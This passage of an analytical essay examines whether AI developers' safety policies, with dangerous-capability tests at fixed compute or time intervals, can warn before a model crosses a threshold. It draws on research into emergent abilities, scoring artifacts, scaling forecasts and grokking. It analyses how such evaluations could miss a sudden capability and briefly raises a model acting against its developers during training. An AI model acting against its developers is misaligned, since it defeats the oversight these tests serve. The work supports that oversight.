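If the true slope were 60, the score at OpenAI's next test would be about 38, which would leave time to act. The scores at Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's next tests would be 56 and 67, both past the threshold.

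Test designers have to do this calculation in reverse. The policy sets the buffer at 6×, and they choose the score that triggers the warning. If the danger threshold is 50, the warning score can be as high as 38 when the slope is 15 points per tenfold increase, but only 3 when the slope is 60. Above a slope of 64, no warning score is low enough, because a model that scores zero could pass 50 within the buffer. Setting the warning score therefore requires a value for L, which test scores alone cannot provide.

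In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. The company considered the risk minimal for the time being because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. That judgement may have been sound in 2024, but it includes no number that could be used to calculate a margin.

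The rules that set intervals in months also imply a maximum rate of improvement. With the same two scores, Google DeepMind's three-month buffer allows for elicitation adding at most 10 points a month. But if a company doubles its research staff, or AI systems take over part of the research, three months can bring much more improvement than they did when the company chose the interval.

### From fixed factors to case-by-case judgement

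According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company kept the fourfold interval in October 2024 but lengthened the time limit from three to six months of accumulated improvements after pretraining. It did so because the shorter limit had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. Anthropic also dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to set its size precisely. Instead, staff had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold and estimate informally how further scaling would change its performance.

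In the 2023 policy, testing every 4× was safe because the warning came 6× early. Once the company stopped stating how early the warning came, nothing in the rule showed that 4× was short enough.

Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, contains neither factor. The company now publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Anthropic gives two main reasons for the change. The first is that if one company pauses alone, less careful competitors may take the lead, so Anthropic no longer promises to meet its strictest standards regardless of what others do. The second is that fixed lists of safeguards for future capability levels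 were too rigid, so it now asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk.

Version 3.4 includes a threshold for the speed of progress. Anthropic will treat AI research as dangerously automated if, among other conditions, general capabilities progress at double the rate it would otherwise expect. In the company's example, effective compute normally grows 9-fold a year, and double that rate is 81-fold. At the doubled rate, effective compute grows 9-fold in six months instead of 3-fold, which is more than the old buffer allowed. A schedule set in months therefore gives the least protection when progress speeds up, unless the company notices the change and carries out the extra analyses.

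Google DeepMind has kept a buffer. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" designed to flag when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The description of this process gives no multiple of compute or number of months. The company assesses each new frontier model before its first external release, and reassesses later versions if their capabilities have grown enough to undermine the case for accepting the risk. It may test more often, or move an alert threshold, if the rate of progress suggests that the buffer has become too small. This is sensible if progress speeds up gradually, but the company adjusts the buffer only after it has seen the faster progress.

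OpenAI's model Astra has no margin left below the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so its safety has to come from safeguards. In the April 2025 revision of its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets the threshold, OpenAI explained that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. In August 2026, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might meet the threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that a new framework was on the way. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold.

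OpenAI now proposes to examine each training run separately. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published later that month, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI expects rigorous safety cases to be hard to make for AI because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

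### The approximate continuity assumption

Even without fixed factors, a developer that plans from test results has to assume that the next model will not be wildly different from the last. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) defend this assumption at length in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, where they call it approximate continuity. They assume that general AI capabilities will grow fairly smoothly and predictably, without large discontinuous jumps, relative to computation, research effort and data.

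The assumption covers general capabilities, so a single skill may still jump. It also describes how capabilities change with inputs, not with calendar time. If AI systems begin to do AI research, capabilities may rise sharply within months, but research effort will have risen sharply too, so capabilities can still increase smoothly relative to inputs. The assumption therefore offers some support for testing intervals based on effective compute, but none for intervals of three or six months.

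Shah and colleagues rely on continuity because it lets a developer correct mistakes along the way and prepare for the next few steps in scale rather than for an arbitrarily capable system. They accept sudden gains that are not too large, too frequent or too general. By "too large" they mean that a model goes from completely incapable of a task to reliably capable in one step. They also note that less predictable gains require wider safety margins.

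Shah and colleagues support the assumption with four claims. The first is that large jumps are rare in fields where many people are trying hard to improve something. Such work divides into many smaller problems. If progress requires solving all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If different solutions can substitute for one another, total progress is the sum of many partly independent contributions, which varies less than any single contribution. As evidence, they cite a historical search by Grace and colleagues, which found several cases where a technology jumped ahead by more than a century of progress at its earlier rate. Because the search had been so extensive, Grace judged the base rate of such jumps to be fairly low. The cases still show that jumps can happen despite intense effort, and Shah and colleagues accept that a new paradigm could make this history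 a poor guide.

The second claim is that broad measures of AI capability have not shown large, sudden jumps. In 2024, Owen predicted aggregate scores on two large collections of test questions, BIG-Bench and MMLU, across a tenfold increase in compute, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error over 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of its compute. Ruan and colleagues found that three underlying factors explained most of the variation in eight standard benchmarks, and that the most important one rose smoothly over five orders of magnitude of compute. This is the best evidence of the four for smooth growth, but it covers only averages and common factors.

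The third claim concerns narrow tasks, on many of which researchers have reported little progress with scale and then abrupt improvement. Shah and colleagues found that most of these jumps did not exceed 50 percentage points. Performance almost never went from chance level to above 90% in one step of scaling, though later tests on simulated computer networks cast some doubt on that claim. Their literature search found only a few exceptions, including GPT-3's gain on MAWPS, a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4's on Hindsight Neglect, a task from a contest to find problems on which language models scale badly. The first gain came with more than a tenfold increase in training compute and the second, by outside estimates, with roughly a tenfold increase. Shah and colleagues add that many apparent jumps may come from having few data points or from the way a test is scored, but they concede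 that the scoring method that shows a jump is often the one that matters in practice.

The fourth claim is that no specific mechanism proposed for a future jump looks likely. They find threshold effects the most persuasive candidate. For example, a model might become coherent enough in its reasoning to gain many abilities at once. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, is a precedent because it helps only above a certain model size. They answer that average performance with this prompting still improves smoothly with scale, and that other fields also have thresholds but rarely see discontinuous progress. They conclude that the evidence for approximate continuity is relatively robust, but advise caution because no theory rules out a jump.

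### From general capability to one dangerous skill

The definition of approximate continuity does not quantify "large". A developer who wanted a safety margin would have to derive it from the evidence, and the available figures are limited.

Owen's forecast errors of up to 20 points provide the most direct basis for a safety margin. Suppose a model scores 20, the danger threshold is 50, and the trend predicts a gain of g points from a tenfold increase in compute. If the forecast can be 20 points too low, the step is safe only when g + 20 is at most 30, so the predicted gain can be at most 10 points. But this assumes that the next error will be no larger than the largest past one, and that the error for an average score also applies to a single skill.

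Limiting how fast an average score can rise only weakly limits how fast any one task can improve. Suppose a general score is the mean of N tasks, no task gets worse with scale, and the mean can rise by at most L points per tenfold increase in compute. One task could account for all of that rise, so a single task is only bounded by N × L points per tenfold increase. With 17 tasks and L = 15, that is 255 points, and a task could go from 20 to 50 with 0.12 orders of magnitude (about 31%) more compute. With 100 tasks, the same rise could take less than 5% more compute. Broadening a benchmark therefore loosens the bound on each skill, even though it improves the measure of general capability.

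The third claim, which is about single tasks, is not enough to justify the buffer, because the buffer has to rule out jumps much smaller than one from chance to 90%. From a warning level of 20, a gain of 30 points is enough to reach a threshold of 50. A jump of 50 points, which Shah and colleagues count as within the usual range, would take the score to 70. Gradual gains can also be too steep for the buffer. A rise of 80 points spread evenly over a tenfold increase in compute is more than twice as steep as the 38.5 points per tenfold increase that a sixfold buffer allows.

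Shah and colleagues set the bar as high as 90% because the harms they worry about most require a model to carry out complex plans, and an unreliable model would fail somewhere along the way. If the true danger threshold is 90% and no jump exceeds 50 points, a warning level of 40% would be low enough. This reasoning is sound for a danger that needs near-perfect reliability, but companies have sometimes set lower thresholds. Anthropic's 2023 threshold for autonomy was a success rate of 50%, so a jump from near zero to 50% would have crossed it without meeting the 90% standard for a dramatic gain.

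Surprises that "almost never" happen can still occur, and a developer who tracks several dangerous capabilities through many models runs that risk repeatedly. Shah and colleagues accept this and expect to meet the occasional surprise with an emergency effort. They do not claim to derive a safety margin from continuity. Their evidence supports using trends to plan ahead, but it does not provide a value for the Lipschitz constant L that a developer could use to establish that a particular skill will stay below its threshold.

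### When the warning comes too late

A buffer also works only if something measurable appears before the dangerous capability does. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that company policies rely on precursor capabilities, milder abilities that appear first and serve as a warning. They describe two ways this can fail. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability may be smaller than the interval between tests, so that both appear before the next test. The two may also arrive together, perhaps because a third factor produces both, which leaves no warning period.

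The probability of the first failure depends on the gap g between the precursor and the dangerous capability, and on the interval s between tests, both in orders of magnitude of effective compute. If g is at least s, some test must fall inside the gap. If g is smaller and the tests fall at random relative to the gap, the chance that they all miss it is 1 − g/s. For example, if the dangerous capability appears one doubling of effective compute after the precursor, tests at every 4× increase would miss the warning half the time, and tests at every 6× about 61% of the time. Tests at every doubling would always catch it, but possibly too late to respond.

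Companies could test more often. Anthropic suggested in 2023 that higher safety levels might call for a test at every doubling of compute, which would mean seven tests instead of four over a hundredfold increase. Many of the extra tests would have to happen during training, before the model has had all its fine-tuning, when it may score lower than the finished version. Anthropic's experience with its three-month rule also showed that frequent testing can make careful testing harder. If a rushed test understates a model's abilities, the safety buffer is smaller than it appears.

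A company could also set the warning level lower or make the buffer wider. If the slope L is known, these are the same change, since lowering the warning level by 10 points widens the buffer by 10/L orders of magnitude. This would cause more false alarms, and the 2023 policy already had a procedure for replacing tests that turned out to be too cautious. A low warning level also becomes uninformative sooner, because once ordinary models pass it, the company has to judge how far away the real threshold is. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

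None of these remedies helps if the precursor and the dangerous capability appear together. Shah and colleagues' point about bottlenecks is a partial answer, because a harmful plan usually needs several skills and a jump in one doesn't supply the others. But this protects only while another skill is missing. Suppose an attack has four independent stages, and a model succeeds at three of them 95% of the time and at the fourth 5% of the time. The whole attack succeeds in about 4% of attempts. If the success rate at the fourth stage jumps to 60%, the rate for the whole attack rises to 51%. Testing each stage separately before the jump would have shown that the fourth was the only remaining obstacle, but not when the model would overcome it.

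A missed warning matters more when the harm could begin before the finished model is tested. Barnett and Thiergart note that if the worry is misuse by outsiders, a company can still test the finished model thoroughly and decide not to release it, as long as nobody steals it first. But if the model itself might act against its developers during training or internal use, a test at the end of training may come too late.

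## Multi-digit arithmetic and whether sudden gains are an artifact of the metric

Testing at fixed intervals works only if a skill cannot go from harmless to dangerous between two tests. The best-known examples of skills that seemed to rise that fast come from arithmetic. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases from earlier work. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. Performance stays close to random guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs well above it.

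On one set of problems, models had to add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit numbers after seeing two solved examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, until the score rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations, in the model with 13 billion parameters. In Google's LaMDA family, the rise came at 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters. GPT-3 models could add four- and five-digit numbers only at 3.1 × 10²³ operations, about 13 times the compute of the 13-billion-parameter model.

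As with the S-shaped curve discussed earlier, a Lipschitz constant L estimated from the smaller GPT-3 models would have been close to zero, which is far too low. It would have implied an enormous safety margin, even though the flat part of the curve ended at the next model.

People can also misjudge why a curve is flat. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether models understand a word's meaning in a given sentence. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, about eight times GPT-3's compute, without the architectural change they had proposed.

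### How an all-or-nothing score bends a smooth curve

A language model writes its answer as a series of tokens, short pieces of text such as a digit or part of a word. The arithmetic tests gave a point only if every token was right. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that such a rule can make steady improvement look sudden.

Suppose each of n tokens is right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability pⁿ. The slope of this curve, n·pⁿ⁻¹, is the number of points the whole-answer score gains for each point gained in per-token accuracy. A ten-token answer gives these values.

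| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 11% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 35% | 3.9 |
| 95% | 60% | 6.3 |
| 99% | 90% | 9.1 |

The slope approaches n as p approaches 1. So if the per-token curve has a Lipschitz constant of L, the whole-answer curve has a constant of at most n·L, or 10L here. Both curves are smooth, but for the same distance to the danger threshold, a constant ten times as large makes the safety margin one tenth as long.

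How steeply the score rises with compute also depends on how fast p is rising at that point. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo assume, for illustration, that the per-token loss, −ln p, falls as a power of model size. Requiring n correct tokens multiplies this loss by n, which has the same effect as shrinking the model by a fixed factor. On a logarithmic axis, the ten-token curve is therefore the one-token curve shifted to the right. If the loss halves with each tenfold increase in size, the shift is 3.3 orders of magnitude, and neither curve climbs faster than about 25 percentage points per order of magnitude. This is a problem for an analyst because the steep stretch for long answers comes late, when the one-token score is around 90% and climbing by only 6 points per order.

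The same formula limits how much of a sudden gain the scoring can explain. For a whole-answer score to climb from 1% to 80%, the per-token loss has to fall to about a twentieth. If the loss halves with each order of magnitude, that takes more than four orders of magnitude. If a model family made the climb within one, its per-token loss must have fallen about twentyfold in that range. With a four-token answer, its per-token score would have risen from 32% to 95%, which is steep under any scoring rule.

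Multiple-choice scores change even more abruptly. A question is usually scored 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. The score therefore jumps when the correct option becomes the most probable, and no finite Lipschitz constant L can bound a jump. The average over thousands of questions changes more gradually, provided they do not all switch from 0 to 1 at about the same scale.

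A short test makes the effect worse. A model that gets half its tokens right will get a ten-token answer right about once in 1,000 attempts. On a test of 100 questions, it would score zero nine times out of ten, and an analyst might conclude that it had no ability.

### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo first tried this on the four GPT-3 models then open to outside researchers, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match scores rose suddenly with model size. They then rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer, and the improvement became gradual. When they added test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length,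 as pⁿ predicts.

The four models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest. With so few points, a smooth curve can look discontinuous, as Shah and colleagues noted. A curve that looks smooth could also have a steep section between two of the points.

The second test covered BIG-Bench, which has more than 200 tasks. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence, and two metrics, exact match and the multiple-choice score, accounted for more than 92% of the cases that Wei had listed. This share may partly reflect how often researchers use those two metrics. The more direct evidence is that LaMDA's sudden gains on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities. They add that with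 so many combinations of task, metric and model family, a few would look emergent by chance.

In the third test, they created sudden gains on purpose. They trained small image networks to compress and rebuild pictures, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the pictures rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They produced the same effect by requiring a network to classify several handwritten characters in a row without a mistake. These results show that the choice of metric can create a sudden gain, but not that every reported gain arose that way, and the paper states that language models may still have emergent abilities.

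Edit distance also ignores the size of an arithmetic error. If the right answer is 6,277, then 6,278 and 1,277 score the same because each has one wrong digit, though the first is off by 1 and the second by 5,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a worse problem on a word-unscrambling task. The edit-distance score improved steadily at first and then went flat, and it correlated poorly with exact match, which is probably what people care about. A smoother metric is useful as a warning only if it changes before the metric people care about does.

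Wei and colleagues had considered the metric explanation a year earlier and judged it incomplete. They wrote that exact match may hide small improvements that compound, but that sudden gains also occur on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved even in small models whose scores were still close to chance, but this did not let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

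### Which score a safety margin needs

A break-in that takes ten steps does harm only if all ten succeed, so the steep curve is the relevant one. A score that rises more gradually may still be the better one to measure.

Suppose four models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, complete each step of such an attack 50%, 65%, 80% and 95% of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds in 0.1%, 1.3%, 10.7% and 59.9% of attempts. The danger threshold is a success rate of 50%, and the developer has built only the first three models.

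For whole attacks, the steepest slope so far is 9.4 points per order of magnitude of compute. The margin formula gives (50 − 10.7)/9.4, or 4.2 orders of magnitude, which is a factor of about 15,000 in compute. But if reliability keeps rising at the same rate, the attack rate will reach the threshold after 0.89 orders of magnitude, a factor of less than 8.

Another analyst measures accuracy per step and converts the threshold to match. A 50% success rate over ten steps requires 93.3% reliability at each step. The per-step score has risen by a steady 15 points per order of magnitude, so the analyst calculates the correct margin, (93.3 − 80)/15 = 0.89 orders of magnitude. The per-step score works here because the analyst also converted the threshold. If the threshold had stayed at 50% per step, the analyst would already have stopped at the first model. Someone who saw only the slow rise and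 forgot to convert the threshold would see no danger coming.

The second analyst still had to assume that the slope of 15 would hold beyond the last test. The calculation also depends on the number of steps and assumes that they are independent, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge is false for tokens. If some attempts fail at every step and the others at none, 80% reliability per step gives the whole attack an 80% success rate, not 11%. In general, the whole attack can succeed as often as its least reliable step, so a guarantee that does not assume independence has to show that at least one step stays below 50% reliability. Retries can also raise the success rate. If a model can notice a failed step and try it once more, and the second try is independent of the first, its reliability per step rises from 80% to 96%. With independent steps, the whole attack then succeeds 66% of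 the time.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the same multiplication for abilities composed of several skills, each of which may improve smoothly. It also points out that a smooth measure of progress can give early warning of an ability only if someone identifies the measure beforehand. Counting correct digits is an obvious measure for addition, but to choose one for a new kind of cyberattack, a developer would have to know the attack's steps before any model had carried them out.

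### A tipping point in pretraining loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave the strongest reply to the metric explanation in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They replaced compute as the input variable with pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

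On eight datasets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed. Two of these four were MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval. The other two were English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems. Du and colleagues repeated the analysis on the exam questions with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and performance still began to improve only when the loss fell to about 2.2.

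The Brier score did improve before that point, but Du and colleagues argue that this improvement was not skill. Take questions with four options, each correct equally often. A model that always assigns 100% to option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that always assigns 25% to each option scores 0.75, although it is no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Progress on the task begins only below 0.75. Du and colleagues suspect that the same thing happened with LaMDA. By their reconstruction of the scoring, only the largest LaMDA model beat chance on the tasks whose sudden gains had seemed to vanish. They also object to tracking only the probability of the correct answer, since the probability of the wrong options may rise at the same time.

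These results show that changing the metric does not remove every threshold, though scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. Du and colleagues model the score above chance as zero while the loss is above a threshold η, and as rising steadily as the loss falls further below η. Such a curve has a kink at η but can be continuous with a modest Lipschitz constant L, and a developer who knew L could safely step past the kink. But the curve is flat before the kink, so a developer who estimated L from models in that region would get zero, which gives an infinite safety margin.

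If performance on exam questions and word problems starts to improve at the same loss, neither improvement can give early warning of the other, which is also the simultaneous arrival that Barnett and Thiergart warned of. Du and colleagues found their threshold from completed training runs, and its value would not carry over to another company's models, because losses measured on different text are not comparable. They also caution that larger models may have no new tipping points.

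Some irregularities also persist under continuous metrics in other settings. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), for example, models that differed only in their random seed still fell into separate clusters.

### Smooth curves that are hard to forecast

A smooth curve from a better metric may still be hard to extrapolate. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the point at which predictability is lost. They calculated how closely scores on individual questions tracked training compute, using 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and five model families.

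They first measured the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between this measure and compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they restricted the probabilities to the options on offer and rescaled them to add up to 1, the share of questions above 0.75 dropped to 40%. It fell further when they converted the result to right or wrong. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

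Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on how a model spreads probability over the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 40%. It answers correctly if the remaining 60% is spread evenly over the other three, but incorrectly if all of it is on one of them. To predict the score, a forecaster has to know how probability moves among the wrong options as well as towards the right one, and these movements do not cancel out over many questions.

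Switching to the Brier score, which also depends on the wrong options, did not restore the lost correlation. The same metric had made LaMDA's sudden gains disappear the year before. A continuous score can therefore remove a visible jump and still leave the next value hard to predict.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined the experiments behind Gadre and colleagues' accurate forecast of average error. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) improved along the simple curve that forecasters usually assume, which is a straight line after a standard transformation of the loss. Scores on the other 28 got worse with scale, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend or rose sharply along an S-shaped curve.

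Some of this disorder comes from how the experiments were run. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in one group's results and followed a clean scaling law in another's, though both had trained models on some of the same text. The groups had used different architectures, prompts and numbers of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study because the study's models covered too narrow a range of loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho accept that more tasks may follow predictable trends with better methods.

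They also found that the text used to measure loss can change which of two training datasets looks better. This affects the evaluation intervals in company policies. Anthropic had proposed to track effective compute through the loss on a test set, and a different test set could make the measured gap between the same two models larger or smaller.

Forecasts improve when they use more information. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to predict how a model's test scores will develop during training. Its inputs are the scores from the first fifth of a run and the losses on individual tokens, which an average would hide. Over 66 tasks, its predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped formula, even though the researchers gave the formula the true future loss.

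The longest of these forecasts span a fivefold increase in compute, between the fourfold and sixfold intervals that Anthropic and Google DeepMind once used. An average error of 2 points over that distance is small, but a margin depends on the spread of errors:

- The average error was about half a point on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and more than 5 points on BoolQ.
- The network also predicts a range that should contain 80% of results, and it contained 77.6%. The range is honest about its uncertainty, but more than one result in five still fell outside.
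- The S-shaped formula's errors were about four times larger on unfamiliar model families than on new runs of familiar ones. The neural network coped better with the change.

A developer could ask for a range wide enough to hold 99.9% of results, but there are few past examples of such rare surprises to check the range against. The forecasts also stay within a single training run, whereas the next generation of models may have new data, a new architecture and new training methods.

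*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what a margin requires, because it estimates a ceiling instead of a typical score. Using thousands of models released between 2022 and 2026, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute do not exceed. At 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling was 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems and 83% on a test of following instructions. The models had all been trained further after pretraining, as released products are.

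Zhang and colleagues then checked the ceilings against later models. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models under the old ceiling stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the ceiling because training methods had improved and the same compute now produced more skill. A mathematics ceiling fitted in 2024 would thus soon have been too low, even with no increase in compute. They add that a new kind of training method could raise the other ceilings in the same way. Their checks covered only the range of compute used by earlier models, so they did not test whether a ceiling holds for models trained with more compute.

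### Scores that fall before they rise

Performance on some tasks falls as models grow, so we can't rule out a hidden spike between two tests by assuming that capabilities never fall. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest, collected tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the contest's eleven tasks, performance fell and then rose again in sufficiently large models.

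One suggested cause is a distractor, an easier task that resembles the real one. Mid-sized models are good enough to do the easier task and so give the wrong answer, while larger models can tell the two apart. When the researchers added one solved example to the prompt, performance became flat or U-shaped on every task where it had been falling as models grew.

Suppose a dangerous skill followed such a curve and scored 40, 30 and 20 on three successive models. A straight line through these scores would reach zero two models later, and a developer might stop testing for the skill. The Lipschitz condition avoids this mistake because it limits falls and rises equally. A drop of 10 points per order of magnitude shows that L is at least 10, so the score could rise to 50 within three orders of magnitude. The falling scores don't rule out a larger L, which would allow a much faster rise.

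The opposite shape, in which performance improves with scale and then gets worse, is worrying when the score measures safety. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports this shape on a test of prompt injection, in which text that a model should only process contains instructions it should not follow. Anyone who had tested only the smaller models would have expected larger ones to resist such attacks better.

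### Where experts disagree

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that overall performance has improved steadily, but particular capabilities have sometimes appeared unpredictably. For example, models abruptly got better at adding large numbers once they worked step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps really are and whether new methods will be able to forecast them.

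People who expect better forecasts can point out that much of the past confusion came from poor measurement. Shah and colleagues cite work that compared many model families to predict abilities once called emergent, and *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) proposes fine-tuning smaller models to predict an ability before it emerges. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues also found that careless tuning of settings such as the learning rate had led many researchers to conclude wrongly that small models were useless for predicting the pretraining loss of large ones. They found no reliable scaling law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, but with 256 they found an accurate one using models of only 4 to 34 million parameters.

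The same paper also supports the more cautious side. It concludes from earlier work that a well-chosen metric reduces the irregularity of test scores without eliminating it. Models trained on the same data to the same loss tend to have the same capabilities, but researchers often cannot know in advance which capabilities a model will have at a given loss. Small errors also compound as forecasts extend further beyond the data. The two sides disagree about how good forecasts can become, but neither has proposed an upper limit on how steeply a single skill can rise.

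## Small networks that learn suddenly: grokking and variation between random seeds

Researchers seldom train the same large language model twice because training costs so much. But they can train hundreds of copies of a network with a few hundred thousand parameters, record each one's progress closely, and study how the finished networks work internally. These experiments show how steep a learning curve can be and whether anything measurable changes before it starts to rise.

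### The original grokking experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to divide modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 uses only the numbers from 0 to 96 and wraps around like a clock. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. The network had two layers and about 400,000 parameters, and received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no hint that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained it on half of all possible equations and tested it on the other half.

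The network got nearly all the training equations right in fewer than 1,000 steps. Until around step 100,000, it did little better on the unseen equations than guessing, which gives about 1% accuracy. Its accuracy on them then climbed, nearing 100% shortly before step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues called this late success on unseen examples *grokking*.

The input axis here is the number of training steps, which is proportional to compute because each step takes the same amount. Accuracy on unseen equations barely moved while the number of steps grew a hundredfold, then rose by almost 100 points within a further tenfold increase. An analyst who estimated the slope at step 100,000 would have found it near zero, as with the smaller GPT-3 models. With a danger threshold of 50%, even a Lipschitz constant L of 15 points per tenfold increase, as in the first worked example, would have allowed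 (50 − 1)/15 = 3.3 orders of magnitude, or about 1,800 times the compute, but the network passed 50% before compute had grown tenfold.

Switching to a continuous metric, which removes many apparent jumps in language models, would have misled the analyst further, because the loss on unseen equations rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it began to fall.

Power and colleagues chose the settings for this run to show how late the rise can come. The delay also depends heavily on the amount of training data. In a similar task, when the network trained on between 25% and 30% of the equations, removing one percentage point lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50%. Going from 30% to 25% would make the wait five to eight times as long. On a few operations, the network did not learn to handle unseen equations within the allotted steps, even when it trained on 95% of the equations. The training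 score reaches 100% early in all of these cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

### Gradual change inside the network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. It memorized these sums early and began to answer the others correctly after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. From its weights they reconstructed the method it uses to add a and b:

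1. It turns each number into an angle on a circle. The number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. It combines the sines and cosines of the two angles, using standard trigonometric identities, to get the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b.
3. For every possible answer c, it calculates the cosine of 2πk(a + b − c)/113. This is largest, at exactly 1, when c is the right answer.

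A single frequency doesn't clearly separate the right answer from every wrong one. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. The same wrong answer gets −0.990 with k = 35, so adding the two cosines separates it clearly from the right one. The network used five of the 56 available frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that performance dropped when they deleted any of these five from the network's output, and that the loss fell by 70% when they deleted everything else.

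They then went back through the training run with two new measurements. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies are kept. *Excluded loss* is its loss on the training sums when those five are removed, so it rises as the network relies more on the circular method and less on memory. They call such measurements progress measures and use these two to divide the run into three phases.

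| Phase | Epochs | Inside the network | Loss on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | The key frequencies play no part | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall | Still high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | The memorized answers disappear | Drops suddenly |

The network built its general method gradually over 8,000 epochs, while ordinary tests showed no progress. Test performance jumped only when weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, removed the memorized answers that had been interfering with that method.

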